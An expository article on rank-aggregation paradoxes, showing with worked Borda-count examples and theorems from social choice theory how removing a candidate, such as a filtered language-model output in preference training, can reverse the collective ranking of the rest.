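# Pruning paradoxes in rank aggregation: how removing candidate outputs can reverse the ranking of the rest

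## Collective rankings, Borda scores and the removal of a candidate

Rank aggregation merges several orders of the same items into one collective order. Hiring committees use it to rank applicants, and AI developers use it when several people rank the outputs that a language model gave to one prompt. Someone often shortens the list first by removing outputs that are too long, repeat another output or fail a safety check. With the best-known way of merging orders, and with many others, removing one output can reverse the collective order of two that remain, even though no rater has changed their mind.

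The terms used here come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. A *candidate* is one of the items being ranked, and a *rater* is a person or model that orders the candidates. The social choice literature is mostly about elections and uses "voter", but "rater" suits model outputs better. A *profile* is the full list of the raters' orders. An *aggregation rule* turns a profile into one collective order, in which candidates may tie.

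Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, define such a rule for every profile on every non-empty set of candidates. The rule therefore returns separate orders for {a, b, z} and {a, b}. A particular rule may guarantee that both orders rank a and b the same way, but the general definition does not require it.

*Pruning* means removing candidates before applying the rule, while keeping each rater's order of the remaining candidates. The reversals discussed here come from the rule alone, although a shorter list might also change how people judge the candidates left on it.

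### Points and pairs

The *Borda count* gives a candidate one point for each candidate below it in each rater's order, and ranks by total points. With three candidates a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. Borda, in *On elections by ballot*, worked through this profile of 21 raters:

| Raters | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 7 | A, C, B |
| 7 | B, C, A |
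| 6 | C, B, A |

With 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a last, A scores 16 points from eight firsts and thirteen lasts. B scores 21 from seven firsts and seven seconds, and C scores 26 from six firsts and fourteen seconds, so the collective order is C, B, A. Borda himself gave 3, 2 and 1 points and got totals of 47, 42 and 37. Each total is higher by 21, one point per rater, so the order is the same. He was criticizing plurality voting, which counts only first places and would elect A, although 13 of the 21 raters put A last.

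There is a second route to the same scores. Write N(a,b) for the number of raters who place a above b. In the example N(C,A) = 13 and N(A,C) = 8. The full set of these *pairwise counts* is:

| | above A | above B | above C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| B | 13 | – | 8 | 21 |
| C | 13 | 13 | – | 26 |

The sums are the Borda scores, and this is no accident of the numbers. A rater gives candidate a one point for each candidate below it, so the points from one rater are a tally of the pairwise contests that a wins in that rater's order. Adding over raters and grouping the points by opponent gives, for the Borda score S(a),

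S(a) = the sum of N(a,b) over every other candidate b.

Borda proved this for three candidates by showing that a first place on a ballot gives a candidate two votes in the head-to-head contests, a second place gives one, and a third place gives none. He recommended ranked ballots over separate contests only because a long list of candidates would require so many contests.

Goto and Nakada use a centred version of the score, which sums the margins N(a,b) − N(b,a) over all opponents b instead of the raw counts N(a,b). With n raters and m candidates, the centred score equals 2S(a) − n(m − 1), so it ranks candidates exactly as S does. It is negative for candidates below the average. In the example, C scores +10, B scores 0 and A scores −10.

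The Borda count is one of the *scoring rules*, which give a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking. Plurality, another scoring rule, gives one point for first place and none for any other. The mathematician Donald Saari notes in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Voting paradoxes* that only the Borda count ties its ranking to the pairwise contests in this way. The effect of removing a candidate is therefore easiest to see with the Borda count.

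Borda, a French mathematician and naval engineer, read his memoir to the Paris Academy of Sciences on 21 July 1784, one week after the Marquis de Condorcet, the Academy's permanent secretary, had announced his own book on elections. The memoir went to press that year in a volume nominally for 1781, and Condorcet's book followed in 1785. Borda claimed to have presented the ideas in 1770, but no historian has found a trace of that earlier paper, according to *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents* (Brian, 2008).

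Condorcet also started from pairwise counts. Barnett explains in *The French Connection* that Condorcet used the totals only to see who won each contest, whereas Borda added them up. A candidate that beats every other candidate by a majority in head-to-head contests is now called a *Condorcet winner*. In the 21-rater profile, C is the Condorcet winner because it beats both A and B by 13 to 8.

The Borda count does not always rank the Condorcet winner first. Condorcet showed this with an example of 81 voters, which Barnett reproduces. A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. But B beats C by 69 to 12, and because the Borda count takes the size of each victory into account, B finishes with 109 points and A with 101.

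Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Condorcet's first example has 60 voters, of whom 33 prefer A to B, 42 prefer B to C and 35 prefer C to A. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, called a *majority cycle*. Borda scores can't form a cycle because they are numbers, and here they are 69 for B, 58 for A and 53 for C. B ranks first even though a majority prefers A to B, because B gets 42 votes against C while A gets only 25.

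People noticed early on that Borda's comparison of two candidates depended on votes about a third. The Academy adopted his method for its membership elections in 1795 on the advice of the historian and statesman Pierre Daunou, who then turned against it. In a report published in 1803, which Barnett quotes, Daunou complained that Borda's result for two candidates is "variable according to the number of their other competitors" and according to whether those competitors rank before, after or between the two. Removing a competitor changes the gap between two candidates' points from a given rater only if that rater placed the competitor between them. If a rater orders a, z, b, then a gets two points more than b, and removing z reduces the gap to one.

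Borda defended his equal steps by arguing that a rater who writes A, B, C gives no reason to think that B is closer to A than to C. That is a fair argument for a fixed list, but it doesn't help decide which list to use, and the number of steps between two candidates depends on which other candidates are on it.

### Three operations under one name

"Removing" a candidate z can mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

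The first method is to delete z from every rater's order and rescore the remaining candidates. Since S(a) is a sum over opponents, it loses the term N(a,z), and the new score is S(a) − N(a,z). The pairwise counts among the remaining candidates do not change. If a filter removes several candidates at once, each remaining candidate loses one such term for each candidate removed.

The second way to remove z is to compute the scores on the full list and then delete z from the resulting ranking. Each remaining candidate a keeps its score S(a), so no reversal can happen. However, votes against z still count towards the remaining candidates' positions, even though z is no longer a candidate. This method also requires raters to have ordered the full list.

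The third operation is to move z to the bottom of every order and score the full list again. Election officials might do this with a disqualified candidate whose name is already on the ballots. All n raters now rank every survivor above z, so n replaces N(a,z) in a's score, which becomes S(a) − N(a,z) + n. This is the first operation's score plus n for every survivor, so the two operations always rank the survivors in the same order. The textbook chapter *Voting Systems* (Johnson, 2005) treats them as interchangeable for this reason.

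Taking B out of the 21-rater profile shows all three:

| Operation | C | A |
|---|---|---|
| Delete B and rescore | 13 | 8 |
| Keep the old scores | 26 | 16 |
| Move B to the bottom of every order | 34 | 29 |

C stays ahead in each row, by five points in both the first and the third. Without A, C beats B by 13 to 8, and without C, B beats A by the same score. No removal changes the order of the remaining candidates, as most people expect of every profile.

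Whether ranking a candidate z last has the same effect as deleting it depends on the scoring rule. Under the Borda count, both give the same ranking of the remaining candidates. They can give different rankings under the rule that awards one point for every place except the last. If every rater puts z last, all the other candidates get a point from every rater and tie. If z is deleted, each rater has a new last candidate, so the remaining candidates can end up with different scores.

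Pruning is the first operation. A developer who says that a filter "only dropped some bad outputs" probably has the second in mind.

### Which candidate goes

Under the Borda count, removing candidate z subtracts N(a,z) from the score of each remaining candidate a. The effect on the ranking depends on how these amounts differ across the remaining candidates, which depends on what sort of candidate z is.

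Removing a *unanimous loser*, a candidate z that every rater places last, is harmless. N(a,z) = n for every survivor a, so each survivor loses n points and their ranking cannot change.

A *dominated* candidate, one that every rater ranks below the same other candidate (its dominator), looks almost as safe to remove. Johnson takes the term from cooperative game theory, where one alternative dominates another if every participant prefers it. Under the Borda count, a dominated candidate cannot finish first, because its dominator gets at least one more point from each rater. It can still rank high. If all raters order the candidates a, z, b, then z is dominated but comes second.

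The trouble is that dominance fixes only one of the pairwise counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* opens with a profile of 21 voters that shows how much this leaves free:

| Raters | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

All 21 raters place B above D, so B dominates D. The Borda scores are B 44, C 38, A 24 and D 20. Removing D puts C ahead of B by 24 to 23, even though D seems the natural candidate to remove because it is dominated, comes last overall and is nobody's first choice. Only eight raters place D last, and its removal takes 21 points from B, 14 from C and 8 from A.

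D is also an example of a third kind of candidate, one that comes *last in the collective order*. A candidate can come last without having a dominator. In Borda's profile, A comes last with 16 points, yet eight raters put it first and no more than 13 rank any one candidate above it. Which candidate comes last also depends on the rule. On those same ballots, plurality puts C last, while the Borda count puts it first. Goto and Nakada study procedures that remove this kind of candidate in every round by repeatedly eliminating the lowest Borda scorers.

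Finally, an *outside filter* may reject a candidate for reasons unrelated to the raters' orders. In Johnson's example, the managers of a music award disqualify a band for lip-syncing after the votes are in. A model output might be rejected for its length, for breaking a safety rule, for a low score from another model, or for nearly duplicating another output. Such a filter can remove a candidate ranked anywhere in the profile, including the collective winner. An output that another model scores low is not necessarily a unanimous loser, or even dominated, among its raters, and their orders would have to be checked to find out.

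Orders of this kind arise in *preference training*, in which developers tune a language model on judgments of its own outputs. They sample several outputs for a prompt and have raters either order the whole set or choose between two at a time; a complete order can be broken down into pairs. Developers commonly use the pairs to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives any output a numerical score. Under some conditions, these scores can order outputs as a Borda count would. If a single rater orders the outputs of a prompt and nobody pools that order with others, pruning leaves the order of the survivors unchanged. Pruning can change their order once a developer combines the judgments of several raters, whether openly, by adding up points, or implicitly, by fitting one reward model to all of them. If the filter runs after rating, the developer still has the full profile and can compute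 the collective order with and without the rejected outputs. When outputs are filtered before rating, the raters never see the rejected ones, so nobody can tell from the data whether including them would have changed the order of the survivors.

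## Constructed examples of reversal and the arithmetic behind them

Three candidates and two groups of raters are enough for a reversal. The economist Maskin (2024), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, describes an electorate that amounts to this profile of 100 raters:

| Raters | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| 45 | x, z, y |
| 55 | y, x, z |

Maskin, like Borda, gives 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place, so x scores 245, y 210 and z 145. *Arrow's IIA Condition, May's Axioms, and the Borda Count* (Maskin, 2020), an earlier manuscript, lists 215 for y by mistake. Each of the 100 raters gives out six points, so the scores must total 600, and y must have 210. With 2, 1 and 0 points, the scores are 145, 110 and 45, and x still leads y by 35.

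Without z, 45 raters prefer x and 55 prefer y, so y wins by ten.

Removing z reverses the order of x and y, even though every rater places z below x and it finishes last by a wide margin. The 45 raters in the first group place z between x and y, so each gives x two points more than y. Their combined 90-point margin for x exceeds the second group's 55-point margin for y, so x ranks above y. Without z, each of the 45 gives x only one point more than y, and the second group's 55-point margin puts y ahead.

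Maskin keeps z on the list but moves it to the bottom of the 45 orders. On his scale y then beats x by 255 to 245, the same ten-point margin as when z is deleted. He uses the example to defend the Borda count, arguing that z's position is evidence of how strongly a rater prefers x to y.

### Seven raters and two named paradoxes

With three survivors the whole order can turn over. Johnson's textbook chapter works through this profile:

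| Raters | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| 3 | w, x, y, z |
| 2 | x, y, z, w |
| 2 | y, z, w, x |

The scores before and after the removal of z are:

| | y | x | w | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 13 | 12 | 11 | 6 |
| Points won against z | 7 | 5 | 3 | – |
| Without z | 6 | 7 | 8 | – |

The collective order goes from y, x, w to w, x, y. Again the removed candidate came last with a score far below the others, and again the winner dominates it, since all seven raters place y above z. (One of Johnson's tables has 4 for y in the reduced profile. The points in that row add up to 6.)

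Johnson gives two names for this reversal, the "Inverted-Order Paradox" and the "Winner Turns Loser Paradox", but doesn't say who coined them. He refers readers to a 1982 book by the political scientist William Riker and to 1974 work by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn. In *Paradoxes of Voting* (1974), Fishburn examined cases in which the winner on points "becomes a loser when original losers are removed", and cited a 1972 article by Roger Davidson and Robert Odeh on inconsistencies in judging. He also devoted a separate article to the problem, *On the sum-of-ranks winner when losers are removed* (1974).

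In the *inverted-order paradox*, removing a candidate exactly reverses the collective order of the rest. In the *winner-turns-loser paradox*, removing a losing candidate sends the former winner to last place among the survivors. If removing a loser exactly reverses the order, both paradoxes occur. With three or more survivors, the winner can fall to last without an exact reversal, as when y, x, w becomes x, w, y. With two survivors, falling to last is the same as a reversal, so Maskin's profile shows both paradoxes. The 21-voter profile from the Stanford Encyclopedia shows neither, because B only drops from first place to second when D is removed.

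Terminology varies, and Chèze and Fieux (2025), in *The Inversion Paradox and Ranking Methods in Tournaments*, reserve the term "inversion paradox" for cases where the removed candidate was ranked last.

### The gap between two survivors

Since each survivor a loses N(a,z) points when z goes, the gap between two survivors, S(a) − S(b), falls by N(a,z) − N(b,z). To see what that difference consists of, sort the raters by where they put z:

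- A rater who places z below both a and b adds one to N(a,z) and one to N(b,z), so the two cancel.
- A rater who places z above both adds to neither.
- A rater with a above z and z above b adds one to N(a,z) only.
- A rater with b above z and z above a adds one to N(b,z) only.

Write #(a,z,b) for the number of raters who place a above z and z above b, whatever else stands in between. Then

new gap = old gap − #(a,z,b) + #(b,z,a).

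Only raters who placed z between the two candidates have any effect. In Maskin's profile there are 45 with x, z, y and none with y, z, x, so x's lead of 35 becomes 35 − 45 = −10. In the seven-rater profile all the raters who place z between two survivors favour the candidate that was ahead:

| Pair | Old gap | Raters with z between | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| y over x | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| x over w | 1 | 2 | −1 |
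| y over w | 2 | 4 | −2 |

The formula extends to the whole list. A rater who places a above b with k candidates between them gives a exactly k + 1 points more than b, one for b itself and one for each candidate in between. Adding this up over the raters gives

S(a) − S(b) = N(a,b) − N(b,a) + the sum of #(a,z,b) − #(b,z,a) over every other candidate z.

One candidate's Borda lead over another is the majority margin between them plus a contribution from each third candidate. Maskin (2022) uses this fact in *Arrow's Theorem, May's Axioms, and Borda's Rule* to show that two candidates keep their Borda order as long as each rater keeps them in the same order with the same number of candidates between them.

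In the seven-rater profile, five raters prefer x to y and two prefer y to x, which gives y a margin of −3. Candidates z and w each add 2 to that margin, so y leads by one point when both are included. Removing z puts y one point behind x, and removing w as well returns the margin to −3, the majority result.

Whenever the Borda count ranks a above b while a majority prefers b to a, removing all the other candidates reverses the pair. This happens in both of Condorcet's profiles from the previous section, where B has more Borda points than A but loses to A once C is removed.

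### Removals that are safe, and one that only hurts the winner

By the formula, removing a candidate that every rater ranks last cannot reverse the ranking of the rest, because that candidate never stands between two survivors. In Maskin's altered profile, for instance, y leads x by ten points with or without z. The same is true of any group of candidates that every rater places below all the survivors, even if the raters disagree about the order within the group.

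If some raters put a candidate first and all the others put it last, removing it cannot change the ranking of the rest, because nobody placed it between two others. This holds even though the candidate divides raters as sharply as possible. The ranking can change far more after the removal of a candidate that every rater places somewhere in the middle, even if opinions about it are mild.

The case of a dominated candidate is less comfortable. Suppose every rater places d above z, and compare d with any other survivor b. No rater can have the order b, z, d, since that would put z above d. The only correction left is the one that counts against d:

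new gap of d over b = old gap − #(d,z,b).

Removing a dominated candidate can therefore never increase its dominator's gap over any survivor. Every rater who places z above b also places d above z, so d's gap over b falls by exactly #(d,z,b) = N(z,b), the number of raters who prefer the removed candidate to b. The dominator keeps its full lead over b only if b also dominates z.

In Maskin's profile, removing z cuts x's lead over y by 45 points because 45 raters prefer z to y. In the seven-rater profile, y loses 2 points against x and 4 against w when z is removed, because two raters prefer z to x and four prefer z to w. In the Stanford profile, B dominates D. Seven raters prefer D to C, so removing D turns B's lead of 6 over C into a deficit of 1. Thirteen prefer D to A, so B's lead over A shrinks from 20 to 7.

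Counterintuitively, when a filter discards an output because every rater prefers another output, d, then d loses one point from each rater, the most any survivor can lose from one removal. If the filter discards several outputs and d dominates all of them, the losses add up. If d dominates only some of them, removing the others may let it recover some of its loss relative to other survivors, and the formula has to be worked through for each.

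A developer who holds the full orders can also identify pairs that the filter cannot reverse. Suppose a leads b by g points and the filter removes one or more candidates. For each removed candidate, the developer counts the raters who placed it between a and b, in either order, and then adds up the counts. If g is larger than the total, a stays ahead, because each of these raters can lower the gap by at most one point per removed candidate, and no other rater can lower it.

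Both reversals above fail this test, as they must if it is sound. In Maskin's profile the gap is 35 and the count is 45. In the seven-rater profile the gaps are 1, 1 and 2, and the counts are 2, 2 and 4. Several other pairs pass. In the Stanford profile, B leads A by 20 points and 13 raters place D between them, while C leads A by 14 points and 6 raters place D between them. Both leads survive D's removal, at 7 and 8 points. In Borda's own profile, C's 10-point lead over A is also safe, because only seven raters place B between them.

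Someone who has only the collective scores and the number of raters, n, can use a cruder version. Removing a candidate lowers a leader's score by at most one point per rater, so a lead of more than n points for each removed candidate is safe however the raters ordered the candidates. For seven raters and one removal, that means a lead of at least eight points, far more than any of the survivors had.

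### Near-duplicates

Passing the test guarantees that a pair keeps its order. Failing it settles nothing, because raters who place z between a and b in opposite directions offset each other. Johnson's example of a *clone*, a candidate that every rater places right next to another one, has a version of each outcome. Sixty of 100 raters prefer x to y and forty prefer y to x. A third candidate z then joins the list, always directly above or below y:

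| Order, best first | Even split | Uneven split |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 30 | 50 |
| x, z, y | 30 | 10 |
| z, y, x | 20 | 5 |
| y, z, x | 20 | 35 |

With the even split, x scores 120, and y and z score 90 each. Fifty raters place z between x and y, which is more than x's lead of 30, so the pair fails the test. But x stays ahead of y when z is removed. Its lead falls by one point for each of the 30 raters who rank x first and rises by one for each of the 20 who rank y first, which leaves 30 − 30 + 20 = 20.

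With the uneven split x still scores 120, but y scores 125 and wins, although 60 raters put x first. Now 35 raters have z between y and x with y on top, and only ten with x on top. Removing z changes y's lead from 5 to 5 − 35 + 10 = −20, and x wins by 60 to 40. (The correct score for z here is 55. Johnson has 105, which would bring the total to 350, when 100 raters have only 300 points to give.)

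The difference lies in how the raters compare the two near-duplicates, y and z. Johnson's algebra shows that y overtakes x when more than 80 of the 100 raters place y above z. He concedes that two candidates are hardly copies of each other if 85 raters would order them the same way. But the case can arise naturally with language model outputs, since two answers may share nearly all their text while one contains a small error that most raters spot. A near-duplicate filter would then remove the worse answer, and with it the points that had put the better one ahead.

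Adding z to the two-candidate list changes the winner from x to y, and the formula for an addition is the formula for a removal with the signs exchanged. Johnson concludes that an organizer who wants y to win can sponsor a well-chosen losing candidate, though he adds that this takes precise knowledge of the voters' preferences.

### How to build larger examples

The seven-rater profile can be built by a general method. An order of m candidates has m *rotations*, formed by repeatedly moving the first candidate to the end. Each candidate occupies each place exactly once in these m orders, so they all get the same number of points. Adding such a *cyclic block* to a profile therefore never changes the Borda order. But if one candidate is then removed, the others no longer get equal points from the block, so it can affect their order.

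Chèze and Fieux write about tournaments, and treat each order as a round of matches in which the higher candidate always wins. Counting wins is then the same as counting Borda points. Their example for five candidates, put in terms of raters, starts with one rater who orders them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. They add two copies of the cyclic block built from the opposite order, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, which makes eleven raters in all. The two blocks give everyone 20 points and the single rater decides the order:

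| Candidate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 24 | 23 | 22 | 21 | 20 |
| Without 5 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | – |

Deleting candidate 5 turns each block of five orders into a complete cyclic block on the other four, which is neutral, plus one spare copy of 4, 3, 2, 1. The two blocks therefore leave two spare orders, which outweigh the single rater whose order decided the ranking before the deletion. With only one block, there would be one spare order against that rater, and the four remaining candidates would tie at nine points each. Candidate 5 comes last but has no dominator, since two of the eleven raters put it first.

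The seven-rater profile uses the same construction with an incomplete block. It leaves out the one of the four rotations of w, x, y, z that starts with z, so every rater places y above z. Two copies of the other three rotations give y 12 points, x 10 and w 8. Without z, the same six orders form complete cyclic blocks on w, x and y, which tie at 6 points each. The seventh rater orders w, x, y, z. With z included, this vote narrows the gaps between y, x and w from two points to one but leaves their order unchanged. Without z, it breaks the tie and puts w first, x second and y third.

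The construction works for any number of survivors. For k survivors and one removed candidate z, it uses two copies of every rotation of the original order that does not start with z, plus one more copy of the original order, for a total of 2k + 1 raters. Removing z then reverses the order of all k survivors, and the collective winner always dominates z. With four survivors there are nine raters, and the scores change from 21, 20, 19 and 18 to 12, 13, 14 and 15. With two survivors there are five raters, three ranking a, b, z and two ranking b, z, a. On the full list b beats a by 7 to 6, but without z it loses by 2 to 3.

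With three candidates, a reversal in which neither result is a tie needs at least five raters. For b to lead a when a majority prefers a, the number of raters who rank b first, z second and a third must exceed the majority's margin. Only raters who prefer b to a can rank them this way, and a panel of four or fewer never has enough of them.

Reversal does not require equal point gaps between successive places. In *Scoring rules over subsets of alternatives*, Kamwa and Merlin (2015) give a profile of 102 raters in which removing the last-placed of four candidates reverses the order of the other three under every scoring rule, even if the rule for three candidates differs from the rule for four. The full order is a, d, c, b, and without b it is c, d, a. Under plurality, which counts only first places, a has 27, d has 26, c has 25 and b has 24. When b is removed, 18 of its supporters move to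 c and 6 to d, giving c 43, d 32 and a 27.

Under the Borda count, a leads c by 9 points in the same profile but trails by 29 once b is removed. Removing b reduces a's margin over c by one point for each of the 38 raters who rank a above b and b above c. No rater ranks the three in the opposite order, so nothing offsets that loss.

### From possible to likely

The seven-rater example disproves the claim that the Borda count always preserves the order of the remaining candidates when a dominated, last-placed candidate is removed. One counterexample is enough, however many other profiles preserve the order. These examples don't show how often real raters produce such a profile, because the numbers were chosen to make the reversal happen.

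Some of these examples fail if a single rater is added. If an eighth rater joins the seven and orders w, x, y, z, as three of them already do, then w, x and y tie at 14 points on the full list, so there is no ranking of the three to reverse. Maskin's profile is less sensitive. If p of the 100 raters order x, z, y and the rest order y, x, z, then x scores 100 + p and y scores 200 − 2p, so x leads whenever p is at least 34. Without z, y wins whenever p is at most 49, so the reversal occurs for every p from 34 to 49.

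These two groups are also the most favourable case for a reversal. With three candidates, the majority whose preference prevails after a removal must be smaller than two thirds of the raters. Each minority rater can give their favourite at most two points more than its rival, while each majority rater gives the rival at least one point more. If more than two thirds of a panel prefer one output to another, removing a single third output therefore cannot reverse their order. The bound is weaker with longer lists and several removals, because more candidates can be ranked between the two.

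None of this shows how often raters divide in the required way. Kamwa and Merlin note that the general results on scoring rules also leave open whether the paradoxes are "rare oddities". Fishburn tested this by generating profiles at random and concluded that the most extreme forms were very unlikely to arise in practice.

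## Theorems on how widespread the possibility of reversal is

The rotation method builds a reversal for any number of survivors, but it always removes the candidate in last place. With the Borda count, the removed candidate can hold any position in the collective order. To show this, we can add two raters to a profile for any two candidates a and b. The first ranks a, then b, then the other candidates. The second ranks the other candidates in the opposite order, then a, then b. The pair adds 2 to a's margin over b, and all their other preferences cancel. With enough such pairs, we can build a profile with any even margins.

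If a candidate z is to be removed, the margins among the survivors can be set to produce any order without z. A survivor's centred score on the full list is its centred score without z plus its margin over z. The margins over z are still free, so they can be chosen to put the survivors in any other order, with z above, below or among them. Under the Borda count, then, any order of the full list can occur together with any order of the list without z. This includes a full reversal of the survivors, whether z is the winner or a loser.

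### Reversal whichever candidate goes

Fishburn extended the study of such reversals to other rules in *Inverted orders for monotone scoring rules* (1981). A scoring rule is usually called monotone if no place earns fewer points than the place below it. According to Kamwa and Merlin's summary of his theorem, a profile always exists for which removing any candidate reverses the collective order of the rest.

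"Any" is ambiguous here. It could mean that for each candidate there is a profile in which removing that candidate reverses the ranking of the others. The construction above proves this for the Borda count. It could also mean that there is a single profile in which removing any one of the candidates reverses the ranking of the rest, which is a much stronger claim.

Plurality satisfies the stronger claim, at least with three candidates. Saari (1986), in *The Source of Some Paradoxes from Social Choice and Probability*, gives this profile of nine voters:

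| Raters | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | c, a, b |
| 3 | b, a, c |
| 2 | a, b, c |

Ranking the candidates by first-place votes puts c first with 4, b second with 3 and a third with 2. Head to head, however, a beats b by 6 to 3, and both a and b beat c by 5 to 4. Removing any one candidate therefore reverses the order of the other two.

With three or more candidates, the Borda count can't reverse the ranking of the rest after every possible removal. Suppose it did for m candidates. The candidate in last place on the full list would then come first on each of the m − 1 shorter lists that include it, so its centred score would be positive on all of them. Each opponent is missing from exactly one of these lists, so the sum of these scores counts the candidate's margin against each opponent m − 2 times and equals m − 2 times its centred score on the full list. That score would therefore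 have to be positive too, but a candidate in last place has a negative one.

The stronger claim therefore needs a condition that excludes the Borda count, which is a monotone scoring rule, and Kamwa and Merlin's summary doesn't include one. The distinction doesn't matter to a developer who plans to remove one particular output, since even under the weaker claim that removal can reverse the ranking of the remaining outputs.

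### "Anything can happen"

Saari went further and considered every subset of at least two candidates at once. A list of n candidates has 2ⁿ − (n + 1) such subsets, which is 4 for three candidates, 11 for four and 57 for six. Suppose each subset is given its own scoring rule and any order at all, whether or not the orders agree. The theorem, as stated in *The Borda dictionary* (Saari, 1990), is that for almost every choice of scoring rules, a single profile produces all the chosen orders.

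He suggests picking the orders with a random number generator. Another of his examples is more unsettling because it looks so orderly. Every subset of the candidates is ranked in the order 1, 2, …, n, except the subset that leaves out only candidate n, which is ranked in reverse. Someone could check many other shortlists of these candidates and find perfect agreement.

Saari gives a geometric reason for such results. A profile can be described by the share of raters who hold each possible order. If all orders are equally common, every candidate ties with every other on every subset. If the comparisons can vary independently, slight changes in the shares can break these ties in any combination of directions. The shares can always be fractions, so a finite panel of raters can reproduce each combination. The theorem sets no limit on the panel's size, so the panel may have to be large.

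The three-candidate case shows what "independently" requires. There are six possible orders, and their shares sum to one, so the shares can vary in five independent ways. The three pairwise margins account for three of these. Plurality scores on the full list account for the other two, because the margins do not determine first-place counts, so every combination of full-list and pairwise orders is possible. Borda scores are sums of pairwise counts, so the three margins determine the full-list order and some combinations can never occur. According to Saari, the Borda count is the only scoring rule for three candidates that excludes any combinations.

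"Almost every" refers to the scoring rules, not to how common the profiles are. The exceptional rules satisfy certain polynomial equations, and they fill no volume in the space of possible point scales, just as a curve fills no area on a page. They can still matter in practice, because people choose rules for their simplicity and not at random. The Borda count is an exception, but plurality and the rule that gives a point for every place except the last are not. Kamwa and Merlin record in the working-paper version of their article that both of these allow every list of orders.

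### What the Borda count excludes

Saari calls the set of all lists of orders that a rule can produce the rule's *dictionary*. The Borda count has the smallest dictionary of any scoring rule. Every other scoring rule can produce all the lists that the Borda count can, as well as some that it can't.

Saari also proves that, for each list the Borda count allows, a single profile gives the same orders under every scoring rule. The 102-rater profile from the previous section, in which every scoring rule reverses three survivors, is an example. Switching from Borda's equal steps to another point scale therefore does not always prevent reversals.

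According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry, plurality allows more than 10⁵⁰ times as many lists as the Borda count when there are six candidates. Plurality allows every possible list, so its total is the product of the number of possible orders, counting ties, for each set of candidates: 3 for each of the 15 pairs, 13 for each of the 20 triples, and so on up to 4,683 for the full set of six. That product is about 4 × 10⁷⁷, so the Borda count allows fewer than 5 × 10²⁷ lists.

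That is a huge reduction, but the ratio doesn't estimate how much less often the Borda count gives inconsistent rankings, because every list of rankings is counted equally, whether one profile in three produces it or one in a billion. The reduction also doesn't rule out the reversal at issue here, since any order of the full set of candidates can still occur with any order of those left after one given removal. The lists that the Borda count excludes are ruled out by their rankings of several subsets taken together. For instance, a candidate that ranks first in every subset of some fixed size cannot rank last in any larger subset. Applied to subsets of two, this means that the Borda count never ranks a Condorcet winner last.

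With four or more candidates, other scoring rules can offer a guarantee of this kind if they use the right points for each length of list. Suppose that lists of three give p points for first place, q for second and none for third. Kamwa and Merlin cite Saari's result that the matching points for four candidates are 3p, p + 2q, 2q and 0. These are the totals a candidate earns across the three shorter lists that include it. For example, a rater's second choice out of four is first on the list that omits the top choice and second on the other two, so it earns p + 2q. Plurality on three candidates, with p = 1 and q = 0, therefore matches the scale 3, 1, 0, 0 on four candidates rather than plurality.

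The Borda count has the smallest dictionary only among scoring rules. Copeland's rule, which ranks candidates by how many others they beat by a majority, has an even smaller one, according to a result that Kamwa and Merlin attribute to Saari and Merlin.

### A reversal theorem for tournaments

Saari's theorem relies on a very large choice of profiles and covers only scoring rules. Chèze and Fieux take a different route, deriving reversals from three properties that a ranking method may have whether or not it awards points by place. They call the candidates players, one rater's order a *perfect tournament* and a complete cyclic block a *Condorcet tournament*. The three properties are:

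- **Natural.** If the results consist of a single perfect tournament, the method ranks the players in the order of that tournament.
- **Reducible by Condorcet tournaments.** Adding any number of copies of a cyclic block leaves the ranking unchanged. Such a block seems to give no reason to rank anyone above anyone else.
- **Long tournament property.** If one set of results gives a ranking without ties, then adding enough copies of it to any other set of results gives that same ranking.

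Any method with all three sometimes reverses the order of the remaining players when the last-placed player leaves. The proof has four steps:

1. Start with one perfect tournament in the order 1, 2, …, n. A natural method returns this order.
2. Add k copies of the cyclic block built from the opposite order, n, n − 1, …, 1. By reducibility, the ranking stays at 1, 2, …, n.
3. Delete player n. The rotation that began with n and the rotation that ended with n now both read n − 1, …, 2, 1, so each block leaves one spare copy of this order besides a complete block for the remaining players.
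4. Drop the complete blocks, which reducibility allows. One tournament in the order 1, 2, …, n − 1 now stands against k in the opposite order. By the long tournament property, the opposite order prevails once k is large enough.

The eleven-rater example from the previous section is the case n = 5 and k = 2. Chèze and Fieux also apply two methods from American college football to this example. Massey's method uses least squares to fit ratings whose differences are as close as possible to the score differences in the matches. Colley's method starts from each player's share of wins, pulled slightly towards one half, and adjusts it for the strength of opponents.

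| Player | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | 24 | 23 | 22 | 21 | 20 |
| Wins without 5 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | – |
| Massey | 0.073 | 0.036 | 0 | −0.036 | −0.073 |
| Massey without 5 | −0.068 | −0.023 | 0.023 | 0.068 | – |
| Colley | 0.535 | 0.518 | 0.500 | 0.482 | 0.465 |
| Colley without 5 | 0.467 | 0.489 | 0.511 | 0.533 | – |

All three methods turn 1, 2, 3, 4 into 4, 3, 2, 1. Some of this agreement is expected, because when every pair of players meets equally often and every match ends 1–0, Massey and Colley ratings are wins minus losses on a different scale. They must therefore rank the players as the Borda count does.

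Match scores can affect whether the ranking under Massey's method reverses. If the wins in the single perfect tournament are by 3–0, two blocks are no longer enough to reverse it. Four would be enough, since the spare copies would then outweigh the single tournament by 4 to 3.

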